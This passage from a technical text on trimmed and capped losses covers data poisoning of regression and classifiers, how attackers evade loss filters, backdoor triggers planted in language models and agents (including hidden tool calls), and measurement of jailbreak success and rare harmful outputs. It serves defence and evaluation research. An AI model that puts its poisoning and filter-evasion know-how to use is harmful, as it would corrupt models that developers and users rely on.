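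If TRIM finds the best combination of model and kept items, the damage from p planted items is limited. The total squared error on the n kept items can't exceed the lowest total that any model has on the n clean ones, because keeping exactly those was an option. At least n − p of the kept items are clean, so their mean squared error is at most n/(n − p) times the best clean value. With one planted item for every five clean ones, the factor is 1.25. This bound holds for any planted items. However, it doesn't cover the clean items that TRIM drops, which can number up to p and may be the ones the model predicts worst. TRIM can also stop at a combination that is not the best.

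Jagielski and colleagues tested attacks that planted up to 20% of the items in data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices. Against undefended models, the attacks raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 155.7. When 20% of the warfarin data was planted, half of the doses predicted by one common type of linear model changed by 139% or more.

One attack on the house price data raised the error of ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, by a factor of 60. Huber's loss made the error another 3.28 times larger. RONI, which rejects items that worsen predictions on a small validation sample, made it 18% larger. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and discards items far from the fit, still left the error at 4.66 times its original value. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the original on all three data sets.

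Jagielski and colleagues attribute the other methods' failures to planted items that resemble clean ones, since those methods were designed for items far from the rest. But Huber's loss works against some attacks. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) added 2% planted records to the warfarin data, about the share that each of its 59 contributors supplied on average. The median absolute error of seven regression methods rose from 8.49 to 11.07, but with Huber's loss it rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. The planted records combined realistic inputs with false outcomes, the kind of error that Huber's loss limits best.

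#### Guessing the planted share

Like the earlier trimming method, TRIM requires an estimate of the contaminated share. Müller and colleagues set that share to 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error rose when the guess was too low, because planted items stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean items. As with a negative tilt, contaminated validation data make cross-validation unreliable.

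iTrim, an extension of TRIM, runs TRIM with increasing guesses of how many items were planted and records the training loss each time. The loss falls steeply as long as each increase removes more planted items, then becomes almost flat. iTrim picks the guess at which the loss stops falling by more than a set threshold. On the warfarin data, it brought the median error back from 11.07 to 8.51.

Müller and colleagues then compared the two methods on 26 data sets with up to 10% planted items. They gave TRIM a fixed guess of 14% for the planted share, assuming that a cautious developer would rather guess too high. iTrim did better, especially when the true share was far below 14%. Thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.05 gave similar results, with all outcomes scaled between 0 and 1.

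The bend in the curve is visible only if planted items have much larger losses than clean ones. In data with many rare but legitimate cases, the loss would fall more gradually. The attacks in both studies targeted models without a defence, so neither study tested how well trimming works against an attacker who expects it.

### Harmful items with ordinary losses

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attackers who expect a filter. The defender removes the most anomalous 5% of each class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. Koh and colleagues tested five filters, one at a time. One removes the items with the largest losses under a model trained on all the data. The others use measures such as distance from the class centre or from the nearest neighbours.

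The attacks planted items equal to 3% of the clean data. Although each filter removed more items than this, test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

The loss filter can fail because it measures losses after the planted items have changed the model. If the planted items are consistent with one another, fitting one helps fit the rest, so their losses fall during training. In the earlier regression example with an input of 1,000, trimming after training would have removed good items before the bad one. A planted item that still has a large loss after training may have had little effect on the model.

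The loss filter did work against an older attack that did not keep the losses of its planted items low, holding the Enron error to 10.0%. It also greatly reduced the damage from the new attacks when the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker had assumed. The other four filters gained little from such a mismatch. Low losses under one model evidently do not guarantee low losses under another, so a developer who keeps the training method secret gets more protection from trimming.

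Stronger regularization penalizes large parameters and so reduces the effect of any single item, but it often increased errors on clean data. A more constrained model is less able to fit the clean and the planted items together.

The conditions favored these attackers, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and who attacked linear models. The study proves that items can be harmful without having large losses, but it doesn't establish how often a real attacker could create such items.

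### Hidden triggers

All the attacks above make a model worse in general. A backdoor attack makes it misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a mark in an image. The model performs normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

Backdoor items often have very low losses by the end of training. Each one pairs the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, so the trigger predicts that behaviour perfectly. A model can also learn this association without doing worse on the clean data, where the trigger doesn't occur. A random wrong label is much harder to fit, because it contradicts the labels of similar items and the model has to memorize it separately.

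Suppose an attacker plants a trigger in 100 of 10,000 training images, and these images each have a loss of 0.01 after training, while 300 difficult clean images have losses above 1. Trimming the 1% of images with the largest losses removes 100 difficult clean images and none of the planted ones. A negative tilt has a similar problem because it gives the planted images slightly more weight than average.

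Anti-backdoor learning, which Yige Li and co-workers proposed in 2021, looks for suspicious items among those with the lowest losses rather than the highest. They observed that networks often learn backdoor items much faster than clean ones, so their method sets aside a small share of items whose losses become unusually low early in training. It later trains the model to raise its loss on these items, so that it unlearns the link between trigger and behaviour. However, losses on easy clean items also fall quickly, and a trigger that is harder to learn would be harder to detect this way.

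Some defences do not depend on training losses. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that developers apply after training. These methods use a small set of clean data to detect a poisoned model, identify inputs that contain a trigger, or restore normal behaviour.

### A near-constant number of documents

Larger data sets would offer some protection if an attacker needed to plant a fixed share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more data, and the standard amount for each size ranged from about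 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack counted as successful if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after about the same number of planted documents.

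The εc bound doesn't help when the planted share is as small as 0.00016%. A cap of 12 on each token's loss would limit the planted tokens' effect on the mean to 0.00002, yet these tokens gave the model a new behaviour. A likely reason more clean data gives so little protection is that it doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it directly opposes what the model learns from the planted documents.

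A loss filter might still have caught this attack. The gibberish consisted of random tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so its average NLL can't fall below log(200,000), or about 12.2, unless the model memorizes it. But Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Ordinary German text has no such minimum loss, so a filter for extreme losses would catch much less of it. Souly and colleagues left the study of defences to later work.

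The number of planted items also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full safety training of a commercial model. Anthropic restricts the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to much larger models is an extrapolation.

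#### Follow-up studies in 2026

Some attacks need more than 250 planted examples. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in agents, language models that can operate software tools, so that a trigger caused a hidden tool call. In 161 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-4B, no backdoor reached the required success rate of 90% with fewer than 750 planted examples, and success became common at about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data, since runs with too few failed even when they made up nearly half of the data.

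Clean data also helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as planted ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial theoretical explanation of the near-constant count of planted items, based on a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. If the planted share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong for the attack to work on a model with fixed features, but only 10 times as strong on a model that learns its own features. The explanation is partial because the required strength still increases as the share falls.

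Poisoning without a trigger seems to depend more on the share of training data that is poisoned. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested planted online discussions meant to make models prefer one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. After the models were trained to follow instructions, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

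### Clipping each item and adding noise

Differentially private training uses per-example clipping and added noise to limit every item's influence, whether its loss is large or small. This limit protects privacy, and it also keeps the model from depending much on any one planted item.

The guarantee concerns probabilities, because training is random. Call the privacy budget b. If one item in the training data changes, then for every possible outcome

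new probability ≤ e^b × old probability + δ

where δ is a very small number. The outcome can be anything, including "the model has this backdoor". With k planted items, the argument applies k times in a row, so the factor becomes e^(kb), and the δ term also grows.

For example, suppose the chance that training produces a certain harmful behaviour is one in a million without any planted items, and b is 1. Leaving δ aside, the upper limits are:

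| Planted items | Factor | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | none |

With 250 planted documents, b would have to be below 0.055 for the guarantee to exclude anything. An attack with more items than the guarantee covers may still fail in practice, because the guarantee is for the worst case. A developer can also clip the combined gradient of all items from one source. If one account posted all 250 documents, they would then count as a single item, but an attacker with 250 accounts would avoid this limit.

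Such small budgets reduce accuracy. Martín Abadi and co-workers, who introduced this form of training for neural networks in 2016, reached 97% accuracy on MNIST with a budget of 8, 95% with a budget of 2 and 90% with a budget of 0.5, compared with 98.3% for ordinary training. Harder tasks and larger models generally lose more. If the algorithm clips 1,000 gradients to length 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 1,000, which is as long as the sum of the gradients would be if they all pointed in the same direction.

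The guarantee also limits the influence of legitimate rare items, so a training method that can't learn from 50 planted images can't learn from 50 images of a rare disease either. Clipping can therefore reduce accuracy more on rare classes than on common ones. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' private models failed to learn a digit from 50 examples.

### Dishonest participants in distributed training

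Developers sometimes divide training among many computers, or among organizations that don't want to share their data. Each worker computes a gradient from its own items, and a central server averages these gradients. One dishonest worker can send an arbitrary gradient without planting any items.

The server can trim the workers' gradients in the same way as losses. For each parameter, it sorts the workers' values, drops the few largest and few smallest, and averages the rest. If nine workers send 1 and one sends −1,000, the mean is −99.1, but the mean without the highest and lowest values is 1. This works as long as the server drops at least as many values at each end as there are dishonest workers.

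Trimming workers has the same two weaknesses as trimming items. Dishonest workers can send slightly wrong values that stay within the normal range and shift the average a little at every step. An honest hospital with unusual patients may also send gradients unlike everyone else's, which the server will drop. Trimming workers also doesn't protect against planted documents that have spread through the data of many honest workers, because those workers' gradients then all point partly in the attacker's direction.

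## What capped and trimmed robustness scores show and hide

An attacker who cannot access the training data can still alter a trained model's inputs. A robustness score measures how well the model performs on altered inputs. To compute it, evaluators first combine the losses on many altered versions of one input, called perturbations, into a single value. They then combine these values over the test set. They can limit extreme losses at either step.

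### First over perturbations, then over inputs

For image classifiers, researchers often allow any perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range. They usually score each image by its average loss over random perturbations, which describes ordinary noise, or by the largest loss an attack can find. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) proposes a power mean of the losses over an input's perturbations, with an exponent q of at least 1. This equals the average at q = 1 and approaches the largest loss as q grows. If 1% of perturbations cause a loss of 10 and the rest a loss of 0.1, the power mean is 0.20 at q = 1, 6.31 at q = 10 and 9.55 at q = 100.

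The table shows the values for three CIFAR-10 models, averaged over test images. Adversarial training means training on the worst perturbations that an attack finds for each training image.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| With random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

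The adversarially trained model is the worst of the three at q = 1 and the best from q = 100 on. Scores at large q are hard to compute because they depend mostly on high-loss perturbations, which random sampling seldom finds. With 500 random perturbations per image, the estimate for the ordinary model at q = 1,000 was only 1.22. Rice and colleagues instead sampled perturbations with a probability proportional to L^t, raised t gradually from 0 to q, and took the geometric mean of the losses they found. A geometric mean normally reduces the influence of large losses, but here those losses are already sampled more often.

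Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, objected that q has no clear relation to how robust a model is. They proposed tolerating a fixed share ρ of perturbations. The value for an input is then the largest loss that remains after dropping the worst share ρ. If only right and wrong answers count, an input passes when the model misclassifies at most a share ρ of its perturbations. This quantile is difficult to minimize directly, so they trained on the CVaR of the losses over perturbations, which is never smaller than the quantile. Their results on CIFAR-10, in percent of test images, were:

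| Training | Unaltered images | Random perturbations, average | Correct on at least 99% of perturbations | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| CVaR over perturbations | 93.8 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The CVaR model passes the 99% test on more images than either of the others, but it fails on almost every image under attack. So for nearly all images, the tolerated 1% contains a perturbation that fools the model. That may be acceptable if the perturbations arise by chance, as with dust on a lens, but passing the test is no protection against an attacker who searches for the worst case.

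#### Which inputs the average includes

Which inputs are scored can matter as much as how the scores are aggregated. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 image classifiers and concluded that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for random perturbations, even on random perturbations. But they computed these scores only over the images that each model classified correctly before any perturbation. The table gives their figures for one network on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.03 and a tolerance of 1%. The third column multiplies the first two to approximate the share of all test images that pass.

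| Training | Correct before perturbation | Passing, among those | Passing, among all images | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | about 0% |
| CVaR over perturbations | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | about 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% |

When all images are counted, training with random noise ranks first and adversarial training last. Leaving out misclassified images in effect trims each model's own hardest cases, which are 16% of the images for the adversarially trained model and 5% for the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that a stable wrong answer is not robustness, and they cite the principle that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. But that principle supports counting the image as a failure, as the formula of Robey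 and colleagues does, rather than leaving it out. Adversarial training still does better against larger perturbations. At a radius of 0.12, the adversarially trained model correctly classifies about 80% of randomly perturbed images over all images, against 66% for the model trained with noise.

The outer aggregate is nearly always a mean. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that a score based on the single worst input would depend on whether that input happens to be in the test set.

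#### Repeated attempts on a language model

Tests of language models have the same two levels. The input is a harmful request, and because the model samples its answers at random, a tester can repeat the request and may get a different answer. The attack success rate is the share of requests with which the model complied. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that published rates combine the attempts in different ways. In one published comparison, a method that chose the most promising of 392 answers to each request had a success rate of 89%, while a method with one answer per request had 31%. If a model complies with a request only 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%.

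Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an older chat model, at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 elaborate attack methods on this model, but it used a different judge to decide which answers counted as successes.

Two models with the same average success rate can differ greatly when each request is attempted many times. If one model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the others, while another complies with each request 20% of the time, both have a 20% success rate on a single attempt. After 49 attempts per request, the first is still at 20% and the second is close to 100%.

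### Every failure counts as one

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs on which an attack fails to cause a wrong answer. It works like a cap, because each input adds either 0 or 1 to the error count. In a test with 1,000 images, no image can change the score by more than 0.1 percentage points, however large its loss. Unlike an ordinary cap, accuracy also counts even the slightest failure as a full error, so an image the model narrowly gets wrong counts as much as one it gets wrong with high confidence.

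The score is therefore almost the same for different models once nearly every input fails. Rice and colleagues measured a mean loss under attack of 18.1 after ordinary training and 14.2 after training with random perturbations. Robey and colleagues found that both kinds of training give about 1% accuracy under attack.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports the same problem at both ends of the scale. Four chat models all had an attack success rate of 0% when they received 100 harmful requests directly and gave their most probable answers, although their probabilities of harmful answers differed. With 18 standard rewordings of each request, three of the models reached 100%. A score based on the distribution of possible answers still distinguished Mistral-7B (0.78) from the two Qwen2.5 models (both 0.91).

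Such differences may not matter. If a car brakes only when "pedestrian" is the most probable class, it fails to brake whether the model gave the pedestrian a probability of one in a million or one in a hundred million. Mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow is much worse than mistaking a lorry for a bus, but accuracy counts the two errors equally, and the loss may too.

### When the plain mean is right

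There is a simple argument for averaging losses without any limit. It has three premises:

1. The loss on an item measures the real harm that the model's answer causes.
2. The harms from different items add up.
3. The test items are a fair sample of the cases the model will face.

If all three hold, the expected total harm equals the mean loss times the number of cases, and capping large losses understates it. For example, a program might recommend drug doses for 10,000 patients. Its errors add an average of 0.1 days in hospital for 9,990 of them and 200 days each for the other ten, or 2,999 days in total. A second program's errors add 0.2 days for every patient, or 2,000 days in total. With a cap of 10 days per patient, the totals are 1,099 for the first program and 2,000 for the second, so the first gets the better score even though it does more harm.

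An extreme loss often doesn't reflect extreme harm. Developers choose negative log-likelihood (NLL) largely because it is convenient for training. If a classifier's wrong answer leads to the same action whether its NLL is 10 or 20, the extra ten units come from the logarithm and don't measure additional harm. Limiting such extreme values need not hide anything that matters.

The NLL does sometimes measure a practical consequence. A compression program that encodes text with a model's probabilities needs about 29 bits of storage for a token with an NLL of 20 nats. Where the NLL is only a surrogate, an extreme value still indicates a confident error, and people may be more likely to act on a confident answer than on a hesitant one. Capping the NLL at 5 does not make it a better measure of harms such as injuries. It is better to estimate the harm from each kind of error and average those estimates.

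The second premise can fail in either direction. A hundred failures in one hospital on one night may do more than a hundred times the harm of a single failure, because the staff cannot cope with them all, and then even the plain mean understates the harm. In other cases, harm has a ceiling. If a company's liability is limited to $1 million per accident, a cap at $1 million correctly measures the company's losses, but not the victims'.

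As for the third premise, test sets often contain a larger share of difficult or hostile items than ordinary use does, and some of their items may be faulty. Reweighting can correct for an unrepresentative mix if the evaluator knows how common each kind of item is in use. A cap instead reduces every loss above it, whether that kind of item is too common or too rare in the test. Even a fair sample can be too small, and then a capped mean may be closer to the true mean than the plain mean is, as in the earlier Pareto example.

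### A cap that rewards denying a risk

When the items are probability forecasts, a cap also changes which forecast gets the best score. Suppose an event has a probability of 1% and the evaluator caps the NLL at 5. A forecaster who honestly says 1% has a loss of 4.605 if the event happens and 0.010 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says "never" would have an infinite loss if it happens, but the cap reduces this to 5, and her loss is otherwise zero. The expected losses are:

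honest forecast: 0.01 × 4.605 + 0.99 × 0.010 = 0.056

"never": 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.050

A forecaster therefore gets a better expected score by denying the risk. Over 10,000 such forecasts, about 100 events are expected. The honest forecaster's expected total loss is 560, compared with 500 for one who always predicts no event.

To find where this begins, write π for the true probability and c for the cap. The expected loss of the honest forecast is

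π × log(1/π) + (1 − π) × log(1/(1 − π))

For small π, the second term is close to π, so the sum is about π × (log(1/π) + 1). The expected loss of "never" is πc. The honest forecast is worse if log(1/π) + 1 is greater than c, which means

π < e^(1 − c)

For a cap of 5, the threshold is e^(−4), or 1.8%. Choosing a forecast between "never" and the true probability does not help. Any forecast below e^(−5), or 0.7%, gets the full loss of 5 if the event happens, so "never" is the best of these. Above 0.7%, the cap does not affect the event's loss, so the best forecast is the true probability, provided that it is also above 0.7%.

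A higher cap shrinks the affected range without removing it. Denying a risk improves the expected score for risks of up to about 13% at a cap of 3, but only for those below about 0.012%, or one in 8,100, at a cap of 10.

The capped logarithmic score is therefore not strictly proper. With three or more possible outcomes, this also follows from the theory of proper scoring rules. The ordinary logarithmic score is the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, and the capped score is local too.

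A bounded score can still be proper. In the example, the expected Brier score is 0.0099 for the honest forecast and 0.0100 for "never". The honest forecast scores better, but the difference is so small that it could easily disappear in a small test.

Another solution is to limit the forecast instead of the loss. The evaluator replaces any probability below e^(−5) with e^(−5), gives the remaining probability to the other outcome, and then computes the ordinary NLL. A forecast of "never" becomes 0.67%. If the event happens, the loss is still 5, but if it doesn't, the loss is 0.0068 instead of zero. The expected loss of "never" rises to 0.0567, just above the honest forecaster's 0.0560. Nobody can then gain by misreporting a small probability, although all forecasts below the limit get the same score.

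### Trimming as an allowance for failure

Trimming can reward failure more directly. Consider three models, each tested on 10,000 items. The first has a loss of 0.1 on every item. The second has a loss of 0.1 on 9,900 items and 50 on the other 100. The third has a loss of 0.2 on every item.

| Model | Mean loss | Mean without the largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1, but 50 on 1% of items | 0.60 | 0.10 |
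| Always 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The 5% trim gives the model with 100 disasters the same score as the model with none, and a better score than a model that is always slightly less accurate. This would be true for up to 500 disasters.

Developers who know that a trimmed score drops the worst items can exploit the rule. If 4% of the test questions are in Swahili and the trim is large enough to drop them all, a company can stop training its model on Swahili, save money, and keep its score without tampering with the test. It can even raise the score by spending the savings on making the model slightly better in English. Developers who repeatedly choose the version of a model with the best trimmed score will also tend to favour versions that concentrate their failures in a few items, even if nobody intends it.

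A robustness score can similarly tolerate failures on a small share of each image's perturbations. With a tolerance of 1%, a model that fails on 0.9% of the perturbations of every image gets a perfect score, even though it would misclassify about 9,000 of a million randomly perturbed images.

#### Reporting both parts

The remedy is to publish the CVaR next to the trimmed mean. For any trimmed share α, the two together determine the mean:

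mean = (1 − α) × mean of the rest + α × CVaR

For Model A, from the first example of ten items, this gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.18. For Model B, it gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.47.

A capped mean can similarly be reported with the average excess over the cap, taken across all items. The ordinary mean is the sum of the two. With a cap of 1, Model A's capped mean is 0.28 and its average excess is 1.90, while Model B's are 0.37 and 0.10. Reporting the excess separately keeps the capped mean stable and still shows the failures.

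The CVaR is the less reliable of the two parts. In a test with 1,000 items, the CVaR at 1% averages only the ten largest losses, so a single bad record can change it greatly. When it averages more items, it can hide an extreme loss. If it covers the worst 500 of 10,000 items, one loss of 500 raises it by only about 1. Evaluators should therefore publish the worst items too, and they should fix α before they see the losses.

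### Rare failures in a large deployment

Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of items, while people send popular language models billions of queries a day. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test with 1,000 queries will reveal no failure 99.9% of the time. In a billion queries, the same model will give about 1,000 dangerous answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. A single answer is either harmful or not, so a test without harmful answers doesn't reveal how close the model came to giving one. They therefore use each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. One query may have an elicitation probability of one in a million and another one in a thousand, even if neither produced a harmful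 answer during the test.

Their method converts each elicitation probability p into the score −log(−log p) and keeps only the ten highest scores. It then fits a straight line to these scores against log n, where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions if n is large enough.

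For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by two thirds again. The forecast for the worst query is therefore about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

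In a test with 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores are the top 1%, so an evaluator who trimmed the top 1% would discard everything the forecast is based on.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and they report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Typical queries were a poor guide to the worst ones. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies mostly on typical queries, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores.

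Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecasts also extended to at most about a thousand times the number of test queries. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

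#### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities of whole harmful answers. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five models. For each request, they first took the single answer produced by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

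| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models looked almost equally safe on one answer, but their results ranged from 18% to 74% after 10,000 answers. All five models are fairly small and none is a reasoning model, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

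Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in ten in the unsafe version, and each has a weight of 1/1,000. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is the correct one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer. In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals.

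The probability of a harmful answer also depended on how a request was worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Phi-4, rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability will be low when someone else words the same request differently.

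### Faulty test items

Measuring rare failures also makes a test more sensitive to its own errors. In most of these experiments, an automated judge decides whether an answer is harmful. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the measured failure rate is on average

measured rate = (share of failures detected) × (true rate) + (false alarm rate) × (1 − true rate)

If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge detects 90% of harmful answers but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the measured rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate. With 10,000 answers per request and randomly scattered false alarms, almost every request would appear to produce at least one harmful answer. An extreme score can therefore result from the judge's errors. The rate of false alarms may also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often misclassified one of Claude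 2.1's ways of declining a request as compliance, which rarely happened with other models.

The test items can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests they had sent to Llama 2. Another team had written these requests to violate AI companies' usage policies, and had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Many of the requests turned out to be harmless. One in the adult content category asks how creators of such content manage their online presence. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly permitted. The test counts a helpful answer as a failure even when the request is permitted.

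Such items are outliers in the strict sense because they aren't harmful requests. An evaluator might hope to remove their influence by trimming the largest losses. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are harmless. Model C answers all 10 harmless requests and 5 of the 90 harmful ones. Model D refuses the harmless requests but answers 10 harmful ones.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures, all 100 requests | 15% | 10% |
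| After trimming the ten largest losses | 5.6% | 0% |
| After removing the ten harmless requests | 5.6% | 11.1% |

The faulty requests make D look safer than C. Trimming exactly the right number of items gives C the correct score, but it also removes all of D's real failures from its score, so D still looks safer. Someone who reads the requests can see that C is safer.

Trimming goes wrong here because it removes different items for each model, so the two models are no longer scored on the same test. Inspecting the items produces one corrected set for all models and can preserve information that deletion would lose. For example, an evaluator can move the ten harmless requests to a separate test of needless refusals, which C would pass and D would fail. If an item has a wrong reference answer, correcting the answer keeps the item's subject in the test.

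Inspection is practical because evaluators can skip most items with small losses. In this example, they would have to read at most 25 requests to check every recorded failure of both models. But a faulty item can also make a model look better than it is, for instance when the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference answer. These items have small losses, so evaluators should also read a random sample of the items that every model seems to get right.
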